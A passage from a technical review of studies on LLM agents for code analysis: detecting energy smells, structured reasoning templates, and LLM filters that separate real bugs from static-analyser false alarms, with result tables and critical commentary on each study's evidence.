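Agents also found more when they had a precise description of what to look for. Energy smells are code choices that waste electricity, such as building a long text piece by piece in a loop. In *Identifying and Repairing Energy Smells with Agent Skills*, Mehditabar, Rajput and Sharma (2026) ran Claude Code with two models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, on three Python projects. They gave the agent one of three versions of a skill, which is a package of instructions and tools. With the basic version, the agent judged waste from its own knowledge. The second added a catalogue of 12 energy smells and their 65 root causes. The third also added a static analyser, whose findings the agent had to review.

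The table shows how many functions the agent judged to have a smell.

| Project | Functions | Model | Basic | With catalogue | With catalogue and analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sample-apps | 443 | Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 83 | 102 |
| sample-apps | 443 | Haiku 5.5 | 41 | 81 | 56 |
| dx-toolkit | 2,543 | Sonnet 5.5 | 46 | 83 | 178 |
| dx-toolkit | 2,543 | Haiku 5.5 | 57 | 70 | 94 |
| community | 95 | Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
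| community | 95 | Haiku 5.5 | 11 | 15 | 13 |

The catalogue raised the number of smells reported in all six cases. Without an answer key, these counts can't establish precision or recall, and the longer lists could just contain more false alarms. The repairs are firmer evidence, because the researchers measured the energy use of some functions before and after the agents repaired them. Of 258 measured repairs, 177 (68.6%) saved energy. The success rate was similar for all three versions of the skill, at 65% for the basic one, 73% with the catalogue, and 67% with both the catalogue and the analyser. The extra finds were therefore not mostly false alarms, though the agents chose to repair the smells whose repair they expected to save the most energy, so the rest of their lists may be less accurate.

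The analyser's effect is harder to judge. According to the paper, it added between one and 17 functions per session. But Sonnet's count for dx-toolkit rose from 83 to 178, so most of that increase must have another source, perhaps ordinary variation between sessions, since each combination ran only once.

The agents also found waste that the rules had not flagged. After removing duplicates, Mehditabar and colleagues counted 192 repairs, 92 of them in functions where the analyser had reported nothing. About 62% of those 92 saved energy, compared with 69% of the repairs in flagged functions.

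The skill treats each function as a separate unit, and each repair replaces one function. This works for a loop that builds text inefficiently, but less well for waste between modules. If two modules each load the same large file, the functions that load it can both look reasonable. The usual fix is to load the file once and share it, which means changing both functions. Claude Code could open both modules, but a repair that replaces only one function could not make that change.

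## Requiring a traced path and checking warnings with a second method

Many of the errors described so far come from skipped steps, such as guessing what a function does from its name. Requiring an agent to write down every step should reduce these errors. Another remedy is to have a rule-based analyser raise warnings and use a language model only to sort real problems from false alarms. Researchers have tested both remedies, and the results also help show whether a model never read the evidence, misjudged it, or applied a different standard from the people who labelled it.

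### A template for written evidence

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a method they call semi-formal reasoning, in which the agent fills in a template in its prompt. The agent has to state its premises, trace the program's calls, and derive a conclusion from the trace. For questions about code, it also lists every function it examined, with the file, the line and the behaviour it verified, and looks for evidence for the opposite answer. The agent writes all of this in ordinary prose, so no program checks whether the entries are true.

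One test case involved two proposed fixes to how Django prints two-digit years. One fix called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. With an ordinary prompt, the agent assumed this was Python's built-in `format` and concluded that the two fixes were equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when it gets a number. Assuming that `find_status` queries the database is the same kind of mistake.

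The agents could read the whole repository and search it with shell commands, but could not run the project's code. The three tasks were judging whether two fixes would pass and fail the same tests (patch equivalence), finding the faulty lines behind a failing test, and answering questions about code.

| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch equivalence, 170 deliberately hard pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
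| Patch equivalence, 200 random fixes against the known correct one | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| The same 200 fixes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| All faulty lines within five guesses, 90 Java bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| The same 90 bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| The same 15 questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

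Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on the Java bugs and almost nothing on the questions, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. Opus 4.5's nine-point gain on the questions amounts to about one and a third questions. The patch equivalence results are stronger evidence.

The published percentages imply that 100 of the 170 hard pairs behaved alike and 70 differed. The agent claimed a difference in 22 of the 100 matching pairs with the ordinary prompt and in seven with the template. It missed 15 of the 70 real differences with the ordinary prompt and 12 with the template. If we treat a difference as the problem to detect, the written trace removed most of the false alarms but few of the misses.

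Access to more files made little difference by itself. On the 200 random fixes, Opus 4.5 scored 87.5% when it received the modified files in a single prompt and 87.0% when it could explore the repository without the template. This suggests that the template helped mainly by getting the agent to check evidence it could already reach. The template also raised the number of steps on the hard pairs from about 10 to 28. Ugare and Chandra did not test an ordinary prompt with that many steps, so some of the gain may come from taking more steps.

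### Errors that survived the template

Agents that fill in the template can still make unsupported claims, although according to the paper they "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". In the paper's own error analysis, some agents assumed what a function did without tracing it. Others guessed the behaviour of a third-party library from its function names because the source code wasn't available, or noticed a real difference between two fixes and dismissed it as irrelevant.

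The agents still had more trouble finding every faulty line when a bug spanned several files. They also overlooked bugs in classes that the failing test did not call directly. In one case, the test called a parser, but the mistake was in a separate class that held the parser's configuration.

A thorough trace can also make a wrong answer look convincing. In one example, the agent had to say whether a program needed a particular check for a missing folder. It traced five functions, found a way for the folder to be missing, and answered yes, but it had not noticed that code further along already handled that case. Among Claude Code's false alarms, this kind of error is called a missed guard.

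### The template applied to the four files

Ugare and Chandra name code smells as a future use for the template but did not test that use. For the blocking-call example, a version of the template might have one row for each asynchronous handler.

| Handler | Calls, with the file that defines each function | Guard | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `show_user` | `find_user` (`service.py`), `run_query` (`database.py`), `requests.get` | None | Blocks |
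| `show_orders` | `find_orders` (`service.py`), `run_query` (`database.py`), `requests.get` | None | Blocks |
| `show_invoice` | `find_invoice` (`service.py`), `run_query` (`database.py`), `requests.get` | None | Blocks |
| `show_status` | `find_status` (`service.py`), which calls nothing | Not needed | Doesn't block |
| `monthly_report` | None | Not needed | Doesn't block |

Requiring a traced path should catch the false alarm based on the unreferenced import, because `monthly_report` makes no call that the agent could write down. It should also catch the nonexistent data flow. To claim that `show_status` reaches `run_query`, the agent would have to cite the line in `find_status` that makes the call, and there isn't one.

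The template is less certain to fix partial detection. It prompts the agent to follow `show_orders` into `database.py`, but the agent could still write "`run_query` probably waits on the network" and stop there. The `show_invoice` row appears only if somebody has listed the handlers first. In this project, a text search for `async def` would list them. But when the agent is looking for Shotgun Surgery, the list of affected places is what it has to find.

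Each entry names a file and a function, so a program could check the table against a call graph. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar system, in which fixed rules determine whether an agent's finding is recorded. The system accepts a positive finding only if the surrounding software can reproduce the observation behind it.

### Why LLM4FPM gathers definitions from other files

A model that sorts an analyser's warnings only has to judge lines the analyser has already flagged. CacheLint divides the work similarly, using rules to find candidates and a model to look for a guard.

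*Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLM4FPM, developed for C and C++, and shows why the model needs more than the function containing the warning. In one example, a function copies 100 characters into a buffer, and an analyser warns that they won't fit. The program has a 50-character buffer and a 100-character one, and a constant in another file determines which it uses. The constant selects the larger one, so the warning is false, but the analyser's report doesn't include the file containing the constant.

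LLM4FPM works in three steps:

1. A program builds a graph of which files use functions or variables defined in which others, and collects every file that the file with the warning depends on.
2. A second program, called a slicer, keeps only the lines connected to the one in the warning.
3. The open model Qwen2.5-32B reads those lines and the warning, gives five answers, and the most common answer wins.

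Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 7,194 warnings from Juliet, a public collection of synthetic test programs, and then removed one component at a time.

| Version | False alarms kept, of 1,100 | Real bugs not confirmed, of 6,094 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LLM4FPM | 110 | 22 | 0.989 |
| Without the search for other files | 569 | 139 | 0.944 |
| Whole files instead of selected lines | 296 | 53 | 0.972 |
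| Keeping every warning (calculated) | 1,100 | 0 | 0.917 |

The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 110 to 569 false alarms is good evidence that missing files cause errors. The whole-file version also did worse, which suggests that irrelevant code causes errors too. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because keeping every warning already gives an F1 of 0.917. Juliet is public, so the model may have seen parts of it in training.

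The test on eight real projects gives weaker evidence. The team checked 50 results and confirmed that 43 of the warnings were false alarms, 37 of which LLM4FPM had rejected. None of the 50 was a confirmed real bug, so, as Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the test doesn't show whether the tool would discard warnings about real bugs.

All six failures on the real projects began in code extraction. In four, the parser could not handle some C features, so the model received whole functions with too much irrelevant code. In the other two, the extract left out a relevant function. The program calls one of these functions through a pointer, which resembles the lookup by name in the Python example.

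Later filters combine static analysis and LLMs more closely. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* tested several methods on 433 warnings at Tencent, 328 of them false. The best hybrid removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. Checking a warning with an LLM cost at most $0.12, while Tencent's developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each.

### Agents that open the files themselves

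A filter can let an agent look for code instead of extracting it in advance. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested three agents (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. Each agent had to decide whether a given security warning was real.

Their most informative test used 50 CodeQL warnings from five C/C++ projects, whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after Sonnet 4's training data ended. Two people labelled 28 of the warnings as real and 22 as false. SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 judged 96% correctly. When Xiong and Zhang stopped it from opening other files, accuracy fell to 44%. The agent answered "unknown" in all 26 cases that it had judged correctly before and now got wrong, so the drop measures the effect of missing evidence almost directly.

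Supplying the files was not enough either. When Sonnet 4 received all the files the agent had opened in one prompt, it judged 70% of the warnings correctly, compared with 68% for a basic prompt. Many warnings concerned variables that seemed unused. To reject such a warning, the agent searched for later uses of the name, which is also how one would check an unreferenced import.

On 50 warnings from real Java projects, the filters that removed the most false alarms tended to discard more real vulnerabilities.

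| Agent and model | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities discarded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Aider, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages. The totals differ because some runs did not finish.)

The paper's headline result for this test, that agents identified up to 93.3% of false alarms, comes from the configuration in the first row, which also dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. One researcher labelled nearly all of these warnings alone, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the first row and the others is large.

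Xiong and Zhang also tested SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs with known answers. It cut the share of safe programs wrongly flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22.25%). The agent dismissed about 1% of the SQL injections, where it could follow a value from source to sink, and 77% of the weak encryption cases, which it often treated as departures from best practice rather than vulnerabilities. A longer trace would not fix this, because the disagreement is over what counts as a vulnerability.

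### Why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one

One run of the program that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an Android sound driver. The driver checks that a user-supplied number is at most 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-item array. The warning about this code looks false, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed it.

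The flaw depends on a definition elsewhere in the kernel that makes the number a 64-bit value. The driver checks the number and then stores it in 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, becomes 17 when truncated to 32 bits, and makes the loop write past the end of the array.

The team's tool, EVIDENT, takes the final decision away from the model. The model writes a small C program that sets up the conditions around the suspect code. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that accounts for all possible values at once, then checks whether the error can occur in that program. EVIDENT also checks that the model has not narrowed the inputs or bypassed part of the reported path. It dismisses a warning only if Frama-C/Eva rules out the error and the program passes these other checks.

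The test used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and discarded no bugs. Filters that relied on GPT-5.5's own judgment were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate but discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a filter. Zero out of 40 is still compatible with EVIDENT discarding up to about 7% of bugs in general, and the team had debugged its checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model.

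A similar rule for the blocking call would dismiss a warning only if the call graph has no path from the handler to a blocking function. That would work for `show_status`, as long as the program doesn't look up functions by name at run time. This kind of rule doesn't carry over to Shotgun Surgery, which has no error state for an analyser to rule out.

Models also accept reassurance from a tool too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C/C++ functions with notes from an analyser, some of which they had falsified. When the notes falsely reported that a missing check was present, detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that an existing check was missing did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

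Asking the model to verify each note in a separate call, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help.

### Debate and majority voting

Deshapriya and colleagues tested whether several answers are better than one. They labelled warnings from the analysers PMD and SonarQube about Java code from Stack Overflow and the web server Apache Tomcat. The models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, all from 2025. Each model received the warning, the lines of code that the researchers considered relevant, and a description of the rule, adjusted where necessary to match published coding standards.

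The best model's F1 for identifying false warnings ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the four datasets. The highest scores came from the dataset where 105 of 139 warnings were about missing comments, which a model can judge from a single line.

The team then took the rule with the most wrong answers from each analyser. One was the Law of Demeter, a coupling rule under which a method should use only objects close to it and not reach through one object to get at another. The other forbids magic numbers, which are unexplained numbers written directly into code. In the debate, the model played a prosecutor, a defender, a critic and an arbiter, while in the vote it answered five times and the majority answer counted. The table shows the number of correct verdicts.

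| Rule | Model | One answer | Debate | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of Demeter (55 warnings) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 18 | 33 |
| Law of Demeter (55 warnings) | OpenReasoning (32B) | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Law of Demeter (55 warnings) | o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| Magic numbers (63 warnings) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 38 | 39 |
| Magic numbers (63 warnings) | OpenReasoning (32B) | 42 | 35 | 36 |
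| Magic numbers (63 warnings) | o4-mini | 34 | 42 | 41 |

The only improvement was o4-mini's on magic numbers, and it was not statistically significant. Debate made Gemini worse, which was the only clear effect. With o4-mini, a single answer cost about $0.009 per warning, a debate $0.037 and a vote $0.046.

Neither method adds evidence, since every call reads the same lines. If a Law of Demeter warning depended on a class in another file, none of the debaters could see that class. But missing evidence probably doesn't fully explain the errors. Two of the models got only 18 of 55 verdicts right after a debate, when guessing would have got about half right. A more likely reason is that they applied the rule more strictly or more loosely than the people who labelled the warnings, although the study didn't investigate why they failed.

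On some of the datasets, simple classifiers trained on the labelled warnings did better than the language models, which would make sense if the main difficulty were learning one team's standard. Deshapriya and colleagues recommend making the standard configurable because companies and project teams disagree about it, but writing the standard into the prompt didn't solve the problem in their own test.

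### Problems that never produce a warning

A filter can't find a problem that the analyser didn't report. Joern, one of the four analysers that Xiong and Zhang ran on the OWASP Benchmark, flagged only 8.2% of the vulnerable programs, possibly because it comes with few rules for Java. Even a perfect filter would miss the rest. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the same limit for models that revise their own code in response to an analyser's warnings. Developers make up for an analyser's gaps with reviews and tests, which an automatic loop doesn't have.

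In the earlier variant of the example, `run_query` calls `fetch_row` from a private company library. An analyser without a rule for `fetch_row` would raise no warning, so the filter would have no warning to check. An agent with the template needs no rule, but it would have to open the file that defines `fetch_row`. If the library's source code isn't available, the agent can only guess from the name whether the function blocks. A short project file listing the blocking functions, described earlier, would help the agent, and a developer could turn its entries into rules for the analyser.
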